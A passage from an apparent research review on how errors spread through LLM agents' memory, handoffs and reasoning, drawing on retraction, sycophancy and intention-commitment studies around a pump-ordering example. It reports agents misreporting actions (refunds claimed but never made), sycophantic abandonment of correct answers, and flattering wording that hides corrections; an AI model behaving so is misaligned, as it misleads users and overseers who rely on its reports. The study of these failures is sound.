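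Deleting a mistake from the history can also backfire. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models often repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. If the harness removes the failed call from the context, it restores the exact input that led to the call, so a deterministic model will make the same call again.

*FoE* (2026) describes similar chains within the written reasoning of a single model. A wrong value or assumption leads to further errors, each of which can lead to more, so the errors form trees. Correcting the original error greatly reduces new ones, while correcting a later error usually does little because the original is still in the context.

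Whether an inherited error grows or fades depends on what each step does to it. Song and Cai (2027), in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*, express this as a bound. Let e_k be the size of the error after k steps, L the most by which a step can multiply it, and ε the most new error a step can add. Then:

e_(k+1) ≤ L · e_k + ε

If L is 0.5, at most a thousandth of the original error is left after ten steps. If L is 1.2, the error can grow to about six times its original size. These are upper limits, so an error may not grow even when L is above 1. The formula also requires errors whose size can be measured, so it suits a wrong total better than a claim like "P fits". But it does show why a small error that many later steps build on can do more harm than a large one that no later step uses.

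### From a cautious remark to a stored fact

An agent may express a claim with some doubt and later find it in memory without any. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that turn conversations into stored facts for agents. In one set of conversations, somebody mentioned that Alice was an administrator. She later lost that status, but the correction never reached the memory. Both products stored her promotion as a plain fact, and an agent that controlled access then wrongly granted 69% of her requests with one product and 75% with the other. When the correction came up in the same conversation, both products updated the entry and the agent granted none of her requests.

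When the memory said Alice's clearance was "admin", five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. When it said she was "probably" an admin, the rate was between 0% and 40%, depending on the model. Attributing the plain statement to an official system did not raise the rate. When Kwon gave three of the models a reliable directory to check against, they did not wrongly grant any requests. These were small, constructed tests, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the percentages matter less than the way the doubt disappeared. If the pump agent had written "P probably fits, according to D1", a memory product of this kind might have stored only "P fits".

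A stored error can also shape new memories that the agent saves. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this *reproduction* and distinguishes it from *propagation*, where the error affects what an agent does. The second agent propagates "P fits" when it plans the installation around pump P. If it then saves the lesson "P suits systems of this type", it reproduces the error, and deleting the original entry does not remove the lesson.

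### From one agent to the next

Agents that share a memory often have no other source for a claim. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of six agents write to a shared store, then asked another agent questions it could answer only from that store (*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*). When the only relevant belief in the store was false, the agent repeated it in 97% to 99% of cases. The rate for Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the four models, was 97%.

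This does not necessarily show gullibility, since the agent had no other information and declined to answer when the store was empty. When the store held a true belief beside the false one, agents gave only the false answer in 15% of cases, though some gave both answers. Claude Opus 5 mentioned the false answer in 16% of cases, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so in 60%. The true belief helped less as false entries accumulated. With three or more false entries beside a single true one, agents gave only the false answer in 42% of cases.

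Repetition can also look like confirmation. If the second agent reads "P fits" and writes "P is compatible", the memory appears to contain two findings when both rest on D1. Li and colleagues tested the effect of reading the shared memory by preventing agents from doing so while they worked. The Claude agents then proposed about a quarter as many claims, but the number of false claims that entered the store barely changed, from 28 to 27. In this experiment, reading the memory mostly added agreement to falsehoods that had come from outside, which could still mislead a system that accepts claims by counting their supporters. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) reports that nearly all the agents it tested were prone to false group memories of facts they could have checked.

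Direct messages between agents can fail too. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately delayed, removed or altered messages in teams of agents. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80% ended in a failed task. Among the failures with complete records, 21% gave no immediate sign of trouble. That share was 76% when part of a message was missing but the rest was still readable, and zero when a report of evidence was lost. A handoff that drops "according to D1" but keeps "P fits" is a partly missing message of this kind, so agents are likely to miss the fault. The failure rates depend partly on the scoring, because some tasks counted as failed if the supporting evidence was missing, even when the final answer was right.

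How the agents were connected mattered more than which model they used. When a worker's evidence reached the deciding agent both through a verifier and by a direct route, teams completed 53% of the tasks despite the faults. With only one route, they completed about 3%. On tasks that every model and arrangement had attempted, adding the direct route turned 19% to 27% of failures into successes, while changing the model did so for at most 4.5%. But the direct route carried a copy of the same worker's evidence, so it protects against a message that goes wrong on the way and would not help if the worker had misread D1.

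A second chance to observe the world can also help. In one group of administrative tasks, Zhou and colleagues removed the result of an observation in 110 runs. The agents received a later table of results in 82 of these runs and completed 74 of those 82. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

### From a belief to a change in the world

None of the 95 Villanova runs changed a system outside the agents' own workspace, so they can't be used to study how an error affects outside systems. The case of the agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" can. Wang and colleagues took it from a different benchmark, TheAgentCompany. The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, and only the renaming and the misdirected question changed anything outside its workspace. Its observations twice contained evidence of the mix-up, but it kept waiting for Alex and never changed the name back.

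Once an action has changed the world, or was supposed to, later steps depend on how accurately the record describes it. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this with agents that worked in everyday applications. They independently varied whether a database change had taken effect and whether the agent saw a message of success or failure:

| State of the database | Tasks completed after a success message | Tasks completed after a failure message |
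|---|---|---|
| Change had not taken effect | 28% | 45% |
| Change had taken effect | 49% | 38% |

These figures combine gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5. Both models did better when the message was true, and six of the eight models in the wider test clearly showed the same pattern. But when the change was missing despite a success message, the models sent the request again in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the change was there. Something in the later steps had apparently shown them that the record was wrong.

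## Why models keep wrong claims and drop right ones

In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, an agent kept an error despite having evidence against it in its input. The pump agent could do the same by ignoring the newer datasheet. Models also drop correct claims. Suppose that P does fit, and the user writes back, "Are you sure? That doesn't look right to me." The user has given no reason and attached no datasheet, but many models would apologise and take the claim back, and the pump agent could cancel a good order as a result.

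### Wrong answers that a model could have recognised

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied cases where a model had the knowledge to reject its own answer. They asked questions that tend to draw wrong answers, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it in a separate exchange where Hillary Clinton was born. They kept the wrong answer for the test only if the model's replies to such checks contradicted it. A second set of questions named a celebrity's parent and asked for the child. They also included right answers in both sets to see whether models would withdraw those too.

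The researchers then placed the answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. They counted a retraction if the model acknowledged, unprompted, that the answer was wrong or did not meet the request, even if it offered no better answer.

| Model | Wrong answers retracted, birthplace questions | Wrong answers retracted, celebrity questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 15% |
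| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13% | 2% |

The retractions were mostly justified, since between 77% and 99% of the withdrawn answers were wrong. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, retracted 53% of its wrong answers to birthplace questions. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often write something like "Wait, no" and start again, so the low retraction rates may not hold for today's leading models.

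### Why the model lets the answer stand

When a model gives a wrong answer, its internal activity may mark the answer as wrong even though its text doesn't, or may mark it as right at that moment. To find out which, Yang and Jia used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes a score from a model's internal activity. They trained it to separate right from wrong answers to 2,400 unrelated quiz questions, then applied it to the activity just after the model gave its answer.

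Earlier researchers had used such probes to detect whether a statement is true. Here the score was poor at predicting whether the model's own answer was true, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. When a model did not retract a wrong answer, its internal activity tended to resemble its activity after a right one. Yang and Jia call what the score measures the model's momentary belief, which can conflict with the model's reply when someone asks about the fact separately. Uncertainty did not predict retraction as well. For example, whether the model gave varying answers to the same question predicted retraction hardly better than chance.

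The researchers then tested whether this internal state causes retraction. They calculated the average difference in activity between right and wrong quiz answers, and added or subtracted it at the last token of a new answer, a technique called *steering*. Steering towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, while steering towards "right" made them retract almost none. But steering did not improve the models' judgement. In test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, about half of the answers that models retracted under steering had been right.

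Whether the model retracted a wrong answer depended partly on whether it kept writing. Llama 3.1 8B stopped immediately after its answer in 74% of the birthplace cases. When the researchers added the word "is" after the name, which forced the model to continue, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%, although this did not help with the celebrity questions. Retraction also varied with the phrasing of the question. The model retracted 46% of wrong answers to questions that began "Can you name", but only 6% when the question ended "Just name one". A harness that requires a bare "fits" or "does not fit" from the pump agent may likewise cut off the sentence in which the agent would have retracted a wrong answer.

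### The same claim under a different label

The harness also labels each part of a model's input by its source, such as the user, a tool or the agent's own earlier reasoning. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether these labels affect how a model handles an error. They planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among the agent's thoughts and kept only the problems where the agent didn't correct it in the next two turns. They then told the agent to audit its reasoning. In one condition, the false step appeared only among the agent's thoughts. In the others, the agent also saw an exact copy presented as a user message, tool output or a memory entry. Another model judged whether the agent had explicitly identified the step as wrong.

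The team tested 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems in each. In 10 combinations, at least one of the outside labels produced a statistically significant rise in explicit corrections, of 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine remained significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B never named the false step when the step appeared only among its own thoughts, but named it in 87% of cases when the copy came from memory. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 53% to 93%.

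A copy also draws attention to the error, which could explain the gain even without the label. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the false step inside the agent's thoughts, which raised explicit corrections by only about 7 points. When they instead set the copy apart with brackets or neutral tags, Qwen2.5 72B named the error in 33% to 40% of cases, compared with 17% without a copy and 70% when the copy was labelled as memory. Setting the claim apart therefore explains some of the improvement, and labelling it as memory explains more.

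Models that already did well had little room to improve. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, named the error every time, whatever the label. The experimenters also knew which step was false, so they could copy exactly that one. An agent that suspects an error somewhere in thirty steps of work would first have to find it.

### Right answers without a correction

Chen and colleagues found that agents often reached the right final answer without mentioning the false step. When the researchers warned Qwen2.5 72B that its earlier thoughts or arithmetic might contain errors, or told it to restate and verify its intermediate results, it recomputed the answer correctly but named the false step in at most 23% of cases. Relabelling the step made no significant difference to the final answers, but mainly led the agent to say what had been wrong. The researchers conclude that these agents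 could check the claim but lacked *addressability*, the ability to single out one claim in their own reasoning and reject it.

Silent repair is good enough for a maths problem, where only the final answer counts, but not for the pump agent. Suppose the agent rechecks the flange at step 31, finds that P doesn't fit, and plans the rest of the job around pump Q without mentioning the change. Its later work is sound, but everyone who relied on "P fits" is still acting on it. Somebody who reads the history next week will find "P fits" followed by a plan for Q, and may think Q is the mistake.

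Agents can't count on silently correcting their errors either. In a separate test, the researchers planted a false claim while Qwen2.5 72B worked on arithmetic problems it had previously solved correctly. The model adopted the claim in its final answer about 83% of the time when it appeared among the model's own thoughts, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from a user, a tool or memory.

The agents that Li and colleagues tested showed no such resistance to false memories, but they had nothing to check the memories against, whereas a model can recompute 5 × 16. The resistance is also easy to remove. When Chen's team told the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the model adopted the false claim in 70% of cases. An operator might well write such an instruction to save time.

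Models can also make a correction but word it unclearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to users' false statements in five languages and found that models often used affirming phrases and indirect wording that obscured their disagreement. A user who reads "Great question, and P is an excellent choice for many systems" may not reach the correction about the flange.

### Attachment to a first answer

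The apparent author of a claim also affects whether a model changes its answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave the model advice, supposedly from another model, along with the adviser's accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could set its opinion and accuracy. They left the model's first answer visible in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others.

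Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its answer in 13% of trials when it could see its first answer and in 33% when it could not. When the adviser disagreed, those rates were 39% and 85%. Seeing the first answer raised the model's confidence even though it added no new information about the city.

When the researchers attributed the visible first answer to a different model, Gemma's attachment to it disappeared, and Gemma changed its answer about equally often whether or not it could see the first one. Gemma also wasn't simply copying the earlier answer. When the researchers asked which of two numbers is even and planted the wrong answer as Gemma's own, Gemma changed it in 75% of trials.

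Chen and colleagues similarly found that models challenged a claim more readily when it seemed to come from outside. These findings suggest giving the two datasheets to a fresh model that has not seen "P fits", or at least presenting the claim as somebody else's. That would reduce the model's attachment to the claim, but Gemma also gave in to the adviser much more often when its first answer was hidden, even when the adviser deserved little trust.

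### Too much weight on criticism

For a choice between two options, probability theory says how far disagreement should lower a model's confidence. Let c be its confidence in its first answer and a the adviser's accuracy. After the adviser picks the other option, the confidence should be:

c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the answer still has about a 63% chance of being right, so the model should keep it. But when its first answer was hidden, Gemma needed about 96% confidence before it was more likely to keep its choice than abandon it against such an adviser. An adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin flip, so its advice should not change the model's confidence. Gemma still switched more often than not when its confidence was below 77%.

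On average, disagreement changed Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while agreement changed it only about 1.1 times as much as it should have. Gemma also overreacted to disagreement when it could see its first answer. After Kumaran and colleagues accounted for the boost in confidence from seeing that answer, disagreement still had about twice the effect it should have had.

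A single model can therefore hold to its answers too firmly and also give them up too easily. Seeing its own answer makes it overconfident, an objection lowers its confidence too much, and whether it keeps the answer depends on which effect is larger. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see, but all of these models are more than a year old, and choosing between two latitudes is very different from managing an order.

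### Giving way to a user who disagrees

*Sycophancy* is researchers' term for a model's tendency to go along with a user's view even when it is wrong. Newer models still show it. UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The best models answered most questions correctly but often abandoned established facts as soon as a user disagreed, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* that these models were 90% accurate on neutral questions.

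*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which asking "Are you sure?" led chat models to drop between 10% and 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording. Suggesting a particular wrong answer usually has more effect than expressing doubt, and repeating the objection over many turns overturns more answers.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that its eight models almost always held on to well-established facts, whatever kind of pressure the researchers applied. On puzzles, the models gave way more often when it took more clues to refute the user's answer. These findings are hard to reconcile with the climate results, unless many of the climate claims were difficult for a model to check on the spot. The two projects used different questions and different kinds of pressure, so comparing them can't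 show whether that explanation is right.

If agents give way more easily when a claim is harder to check, the pump agent is most likely to give way after compaction has removed the datasheet, D1, from its context. Until then, it can compare the user's objection with the listed flange size, but afterwards it has only its own assertion that "P fits" to weigh against the user's. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* also warns that an agent can carry an unverified concession into its later steps, where it does the same damage as any other early error.

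A bad objection is more persuasive when it comes with an argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) presented wrong suggestions to models in three ways. Two reduced average performance by 11% and 7%. The third, which used a mistaken solution written by one of the tested models, reduced it by 34%. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, which were among the strongest models without the wrong suggestions, became highly vulnerable, while Gemini 3 Flash held up best. In a team of agents, most objections will come with a fluent argument.

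It is not clear which part of training is responsible. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites research that traced sycophancy partly to human raters, who reward agreement. Kumaran and colleagues also consider this explanation, but note that a model that was simply sycophantic would overrate agreement as well as criticism, and Gemma barely overrated agreement. *Locating Sycophancy* reports conflicting results. In one project, small models without chat training abandoned their answers about half the time when merely challenged. Another found that models become more likely to give way mainly when developers train them on preferences, and a third found that instruction training mostly makes models firmer.

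### Why a cure for one failure can worsen the other

A developer could train a model to resist pushback, but some pushback is correct. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately measured how often models gave in to unsupported feedback and how often they changed their answers in response to useful evidence. They tested representative methods for reducing sycophancy, some applied during training and others during use. Methods that made models give in less often also tended to make them less responsive to evidence, and methods that made them more responsive tended to make them give in more. This conflict often remained even when the researchers optimised for both goals together. A pump agent trained to resist pushback might therefore keep its answer not only when a user doubts it but also when it is shown the second datasheet.

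Training a model to retract wrong answers can also make it retract more right ones, as a fine-tuning experiment by Yang and Jia shows. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow each answer with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". On birthplace questions, the share of wrong answers it retracted rose from 26% to 85%. The probe's score also matched the truth more closely after training, which suggests that the model had learned more than the wording of a retraction. But about half the test answers were right, and the published figures imply that the share of these it retracted rose from about 3% to about 24%. On celebrity questions, the share of right answers retracted rose less, from about 4% to about 10%.

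Those side effects matter more for an agent that is usually right. If an agent made 1,000 claims, 900 of them true, and retracted them at the rates from the birthplace test, it would retract about 85 of the 100 false claims and more than 200 of the true ones. These numbers are only illustrative, because a model trained on a more realistic mix of answers would probably retract less readily.

The same arithmetic applies to any prompt to reconsider. Let q be the share of claims that are right, d the share of right claims the prompt causes the agent to drop, and f the share of wrong claims it causes the agent to fix. The prompt improves overall accuracy only if:

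(1 − q)f > qd

If an agent is right 90% of the time, a prompt to reconsider improves accuracy only if it fixes wrong claims at more than nine times the rate at which it drops right ones. If a conflicting datasheet has lowered the chance that "P fits" is true to 50%, the prompt only has to fix wrong claims at a higher rate than it drops right ones. Asking the agent to doubt everything therefore helps much less than asking it about claims that new evidence has called into question. The formula counts every error equally, so important claims deserve more checking than it suggests.

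Longer reasoning may ease the conflict between resisting pressure and correcting errors. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model's reply was too short for it to finish reasoning, measures that stopped it giving in also stopped it correcting itself. With enough room to reason, the two behaviours were no longer linked, and models responded to pushback by correcting themselves more often than by giving in. The paper recommends that tests of sycophancy allow full replies and report how often models correct themselves as well as how often they give in.

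*Not One Belief* reports less encouraging results from tests of conversational question answering. Challenges that offered no argument or evidence led models to drop correct answers, but neither challenging the model nor asking again corrected wrong ones. The type of question may partly explain the difference. More reasoning can uncover a calculation error, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks. If the user asks "Are you sure?" about the flange, the pump agent should reopen the datasheets before defending the claim or apologising for it.

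## When to reopen a settled question

Rechecking the datasheets takes time, and each recheck gives a model another chance to drop a correct claim. An agent that rechecked every claim at each step would get little done, so agents need a policy for when to reopen a settled question. Philosophers and computer scientists worked on this problem from the 1980s onwards, mainly by asking when a person or a robot should reconsider a plan.

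### Why plans should usually stay put

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding everything at the last moment. One reason is that thinking takes time, so it helps to settle some things in advance. Another is that people need to coordinate. Once Bratman has decided to fly home on Sunday evening, he can work out how to get to the airport, and his spouse can plan to meet him.

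A plan also limits the options to consider. Bratman is meeting a friend on Sunday afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine and leaves him to choose between a taxi and a bus. Similarly, once the pump agent has settled on P, it can look for gaskets that suit P and ignore the rest. This works only if plans mostly stay as they are, so Bratman treats not reconsidering as the default, sometimes even when the person has learned something new.

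Someone who learns that a plan is impossible has to reconsider it, because nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe they can't do. Learning of another reason in favour of the plan normally calls for no rethinking. The choice is harder when the news might change the decision, as when someone arrives at a theatre to see a play and finds that the tickets cost more than expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. Reconsidering can disrupt other plans that already depend on the first one, so it can be reasonable to see the play even if they would have chosen the concert had they stopped to think.

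People rarely calculate any of this. They rely on habits, which Bratman considers reasonable if they serve a person well enough over time. He makes an exception when switching would obviously be worth the trouble. Someone who sees this, and has no reason to distrust their own judgement, must reconsider regardless of habit.

Bratman suggested that designers of artificial agents might not need this exception. They could build in whichever policy did best on average and accept that the agent would sometimes stick to a plainly worse plan. This seems less acceptable for a language-model agent. A user left with forty useless pumps will not be satisfied that the policy usually works, especially since the agent can often recognise such a case and describe it.

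His argument also concerns plans, whereas "P fits" is a claim. If pump Q is $5 cheaper, the agent can reasonably keep its plan without comparing the two. But if the agent finds evidence that P doesn't fit, ignoring it would save time without making the claim more reliable. The agent may finish a small task before investigating, but it should not keep telling people as confidently as before that P fits.

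### When an agent may drop an intention

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque turned these ideas into exact conditions for when an agent can drop its goals. An agent with a *persistent goal* keeps it until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. They call an agent fanatically committed if these are its only reasons for dropping a goal. An agent with a relativised commitment can also drop the goal when it believes that some other specified condition holds, such as that the user has called off the project.

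Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguish three strategies. "BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention, which their logic represents separately. If φ is what the agent intends to bring about, each strategy has its own dropping condition:

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | Dropping condition |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has achieved φ | BEL(φ) |
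| Single-minded | it believes it has achieved φ, or no longer believes φ is possible | BEL(φ) or not BEL(φ is possible) |
| Open-minded | it believes it has achieved φ, or no longer has φ as a goal | BEL(φ) or not GOAL(φ is possible) |

Suppose φ is "forty P pumps are running in the plant". A blindly committed agent would keep trying to install the pumps even after learning that they can't be connected. A single-minded agent would stop then, but would carry on if the user merely changed their mind and wanted something quieter. An open-minded agent would stop in the first case because Rao and Georgeff allow an agent to have only goals it believes it can achieve, and in the second case if its goals follow the user's wishes.

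Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent holds an intention forever, and prove from this that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. To prove that it actually succeeds, they must also assume that its beliefs are true, and they admit that real agents often can't meet this assumption. The customer-service agents that reported refunds they had never made would meet the condition for blind commitment if they believed their own reports.

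These conditions also don't account for degrees of doubt. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent believes something only if it holds in every situation the agent considers possible. If the newer datasheet raises even a slight possibility that P can't be connected, a single-minded agent no longer believes that the plan can work and is free to drop it. A fanatically committed agent must continue until it believes that the plan *can't* work, so an ambiguous datasheet doesn't free it, however likely the problem is.

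Rao and Georgeff also describe an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means. An agent that buys things for someone else should probably be closer to the reverse. The user decides what the system is for, so the agent should be more willing to give up on buying pump P than on supplying a pump that works.

### Bold and cautious agents

Experiments can partly answer how often an agent should reconsider. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world to study this, described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). A robot moves around a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff used a simpler version in which the robot only had to reach a hole to fill it.

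Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that reconsidered their plans at different intervals. A *bold* agent finished its current plan before it considered another, a *cautious* agent reconsidered at every clock tick, and a third kind reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. They also varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and measured how many of the available points each agent scored.

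Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time making new plans that were seldom any better. When the world changed very quickly, cautious agents did better, since a bold agent could keep heading for a hole that had already gone. The longer an agent took to make a plan, the more it lost by reconsidering often, so quick planning favoured caution.

Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the work in a richer Tileworld where agents also had to manage their fuel. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate, although the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, then shrank. Pollack's explanation is that a faster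 world leaves less time to think, which favours commitment, but also makes each missed opportunity more damaging, which works against it.

Commitment became a disadvantage in Kinny and Georgeff's experiments but never in Pollack's, perhaps because they tested different policies. Pollack's agents screened out new options that conflicted with their plans but could still respond to important ones, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents considered nothing new until they had finished their current plans.

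The pump agent can compare two flange sizes in seconds, but planning the installation again for another pump could take hours. The Tileworld results therefore suggest that it should check its claim readily and be slower to change its plan. Tileworld leaves out other people, though. A robot that turns away from a hole loses only the steps it has taken, whereas someone may already have hired a crane because of what the pump agent said.

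### Cheap signals that a plan needs another look

In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani objects that Kinny and Georgeff's policies make an agent reconsider on a fixed schedule, regardless of what has happened since it last did so. For example, an agent that earns points by reaching holes can ignore a nearly worthless hole that opens beside it on the way to a valuable one, but it should probably stop and think if a far more valuable one appears.

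Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, had already proposed a design that responds to events. A *filter* discards any option that conflicts with the current plan, unless the option triggers an *override*, in which case the agent compares it with the plan. In their example, a robot called Rosie brings a replacement tube to repair a computer screen. If Rosie finds the contrast turned down, it is clearly worth dropping the plan and turning the contrast up. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, Rosie might spend more time comparing repair with replacement than the better choice would save.

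No override can get every such case right. Making it more sensitive means Rosie misses fewer improvements but wastes more time on comparisons. Cariani adds that the override has to take much less effort than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. He proposes that it compare options only on features the agent already knows or can learn with almost no effort. If the new option is better on any one of them by more than a set threshold, the agent reconsiders. He has not yet tested this proposal against its rivals in simulations.

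For the pump agent, useful features would include the datasheet's part number and date, the listed flange size and the last day to return the order. The agent would reopen its claim if a newer datasheet for the same part listed a different flange size, but not if the supplier added a new photograph to its catalogue.

Designers of language-model agents face the same choice. Some agents plan one step at a time, while others write a full plan and change it only when something goes wrong. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found the two approaches equally accurate on well-defined tasks that involved retrieving and processing data. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, full planning used a third to a half as many tokens as step-by-step planning. Another method, similar to Kinny and Georgeff's fixed intervals, is to prompt the agent to replan every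 K steps, as in *Learning When to Plan* (2025). *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that covers robots and agents that operate computers, considers it unlikely that any fixed interval will suit every situation.

The result for data tasks may not carry over to the pump order. A failed database query usually returns an error, so the agent knows to change its plan. An agent that can see only part of its environment may have to assume missing facts and replan if they prove wrong. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) calls this the aggressive approach and notes that researchers have not systematically studied its trade-off between safety and efficiency. If "P fits" is one of those assumed facts, the agent may not learn that it is wrong until a fitter tries to install P.

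### Good and bad reasons to reopen a claim

A signal is a good reason to reopen "P fits" if the agent would see it much more often when the claim is wrong than when it is right. Probability theory gives the size of the effect:

odds of being wrong after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if wrong ÷ chance of the signal if right)

Suppose one in 200 of the agent's claims about pumps is wrong (all numbers here are invented). After saying that a pump fits, the agent finds a newer datasheet that lists a larger flange. It would find such a sheet for 60% of the pumps that don't fit and 3% of those that do, since some sheets contain misprints or describe other versions. The sheet is therefore 20 times as likely to turn up if the pump doesn't fit, and finding it raises the chance that the claim is wrong from 0.5% to about 9%. The claim is still probably right, but the agent now has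 good reason to check it.

A failed prediction can also reopen a question. If P fits, its bolt holes should line up with those in the user's photograph of the pipe. If they don't, the agent has evidence that it could not have got by rereading D1. If the manufacturer instead withdraws D1, the agent loses its reason for thinking that P fits without gaining any reason to think that it doesn't. It should then rely on whatever other evidence it has, and may need to retract the claim without replacing it.

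A user's displeasure is much weaker evidence of error. If users sound unhappy after 30% of the agent's wrong claims and 25% of its right ones, an unhappy reply raises the chance of error only from 0.5% to 0.6%. Repeating the complaint adds almost nothing, because an unhappy user is likely to repeat it whether or not the agent is wrong. Repetition also adds almost nothing when three agents pass on a warning they all read in the same place, but a second person's independent measurement of the flange does add evidence. Models tend to give way to pressure, so before treating an objection as evidence, the agent should ask what the user has seen.

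A user's displeasure can still be a good reason to change the plan. If the user writes "I don't want P, it's too noisy", an open-minded agent will stop trying to install it. But the agent doesn't need to retract its claim that P fits, which may still be true.

### Past actions are not evidence

Nothing the agent has done by step 31 makes it more likely that P fits, because it would have placed the same order and sent the same email if it had misread D1. The supplier's confirmation shows only that the order exists. Pakhomov and colleagues found that a receipt can confirm a wrong entry.

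If the agent no longer has D1 in its context, its earlier conclusion is still some evidence, like the word of a colleague who has read the datasheet. But the agent should count that evidence only once. The order, the email and the memory entry all rest on the same reading of D1, so they add no further support. Having written "next, install P" also doesn't oblige the agent to install it, since OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives a model's own earlier messages no authority as instructions.

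Having placed the order does make it harder for the agent to switch to another pump. Before the order, it could have given up P and done a little more research. Now somebody has to cancel the order, buy other pumps and perhaps give the customer a new date. The agent should consider these consequences when it decides what to do, but they don't affect whether the flange fits. The $4,800 matters only to the extent that the user can still get some of it back.

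### Standing by, flagging or cancelling

To combine the chance of error with the costs, let p be the chance that "P fits" is wrong. The dollar amounts below are invented.

If the agent stands by its claim and is wrong, the user loses $6,000, which is the price of the pumps plus $1,200 of wasted installation work. If it flags the claim, the user spends $50 worth of time finding the right answer, and replacing the order costs another $200 if P doesn't fit. If the agent cancels at once, it treats the claim as already withdrawn. That also costs $200 if P doesn't fit, but if P does fit, the user loses $900 through the delay and a missed discount. The expected costs in dollars are:

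- standing by: 6000p
- flagging: 50 + 200p
- cancelling at once: 900(1 − p) + 200p

Flagging is cheaper than standing by when 5800p is more than 50, which means p is above about 0.9%. Cancelling is cheaper than flagging only when 900(1 − p) is less than 50, which means p is above about 94%. Between those two values of p, the agent should flag the claim. The range is wide because asking costs $50 and guessing wrong costs far more. If the agent couldn't ask, it would do better to cancel whenever p was above about 13%.

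The answer changes when time is short. Suppose the supplier charges a $1,200 restocking fee on any cancellation after tonight, and the user can't reply until tomorrow. If the agent flags the problem and P doesn't fit, the user also pays that fee, so flagging costs 50 + 1400p. Cancelling is then the cheapest option when p is above about 40%.

| Chance that the claim is wrong | Stand by | Flag, reply in time | Flag, reply too late | Cancel at once |
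|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $30 | $51 | $57 | $897 |
| 9% | $540 | $68 | $176 | $837 |
| 50% | $3,000 | $150 | $750 | $550 |
| 97% | $5,820 | $244 | $1,408 | $221 |

In the earlier example, the user's unhappiness raised p to 0.6%, which is low enough for the agent to stand by its claim. The newer datasheet raised p to 9%, so the agent should flag the claim whether or not the reply will come in time. If one in twenty of the agent's claims were wrong, p would have been above 0.9% even before the newer datasheet turned up, and the agent should have asked the user to confirm the pump before ordering it.

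### What the calculation leaves out

The agent may estimate p too low when it sees the claim as its own, or too high after somebody objects. A poor estimate often does no harm when the user can reply in time. For example, an agent that puts p at 20% when it should be 60% will flag the claim, which is the right choice at both values. When the reply will come too late, the same mistake leads the agent to flag the claim when it should have cancelled, which adds $410 to the expected cost.

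The user may also give the wrong answer. If the user is mistaken one time in ten, whether or not P fits, flagging costs 140 + 690p. Flagging is then the best option only when p is between about 2.6% and 55%, instead of between 0.9% and 94%. An agent that asks somebody who has never seen the pipe may get little more than another guess.

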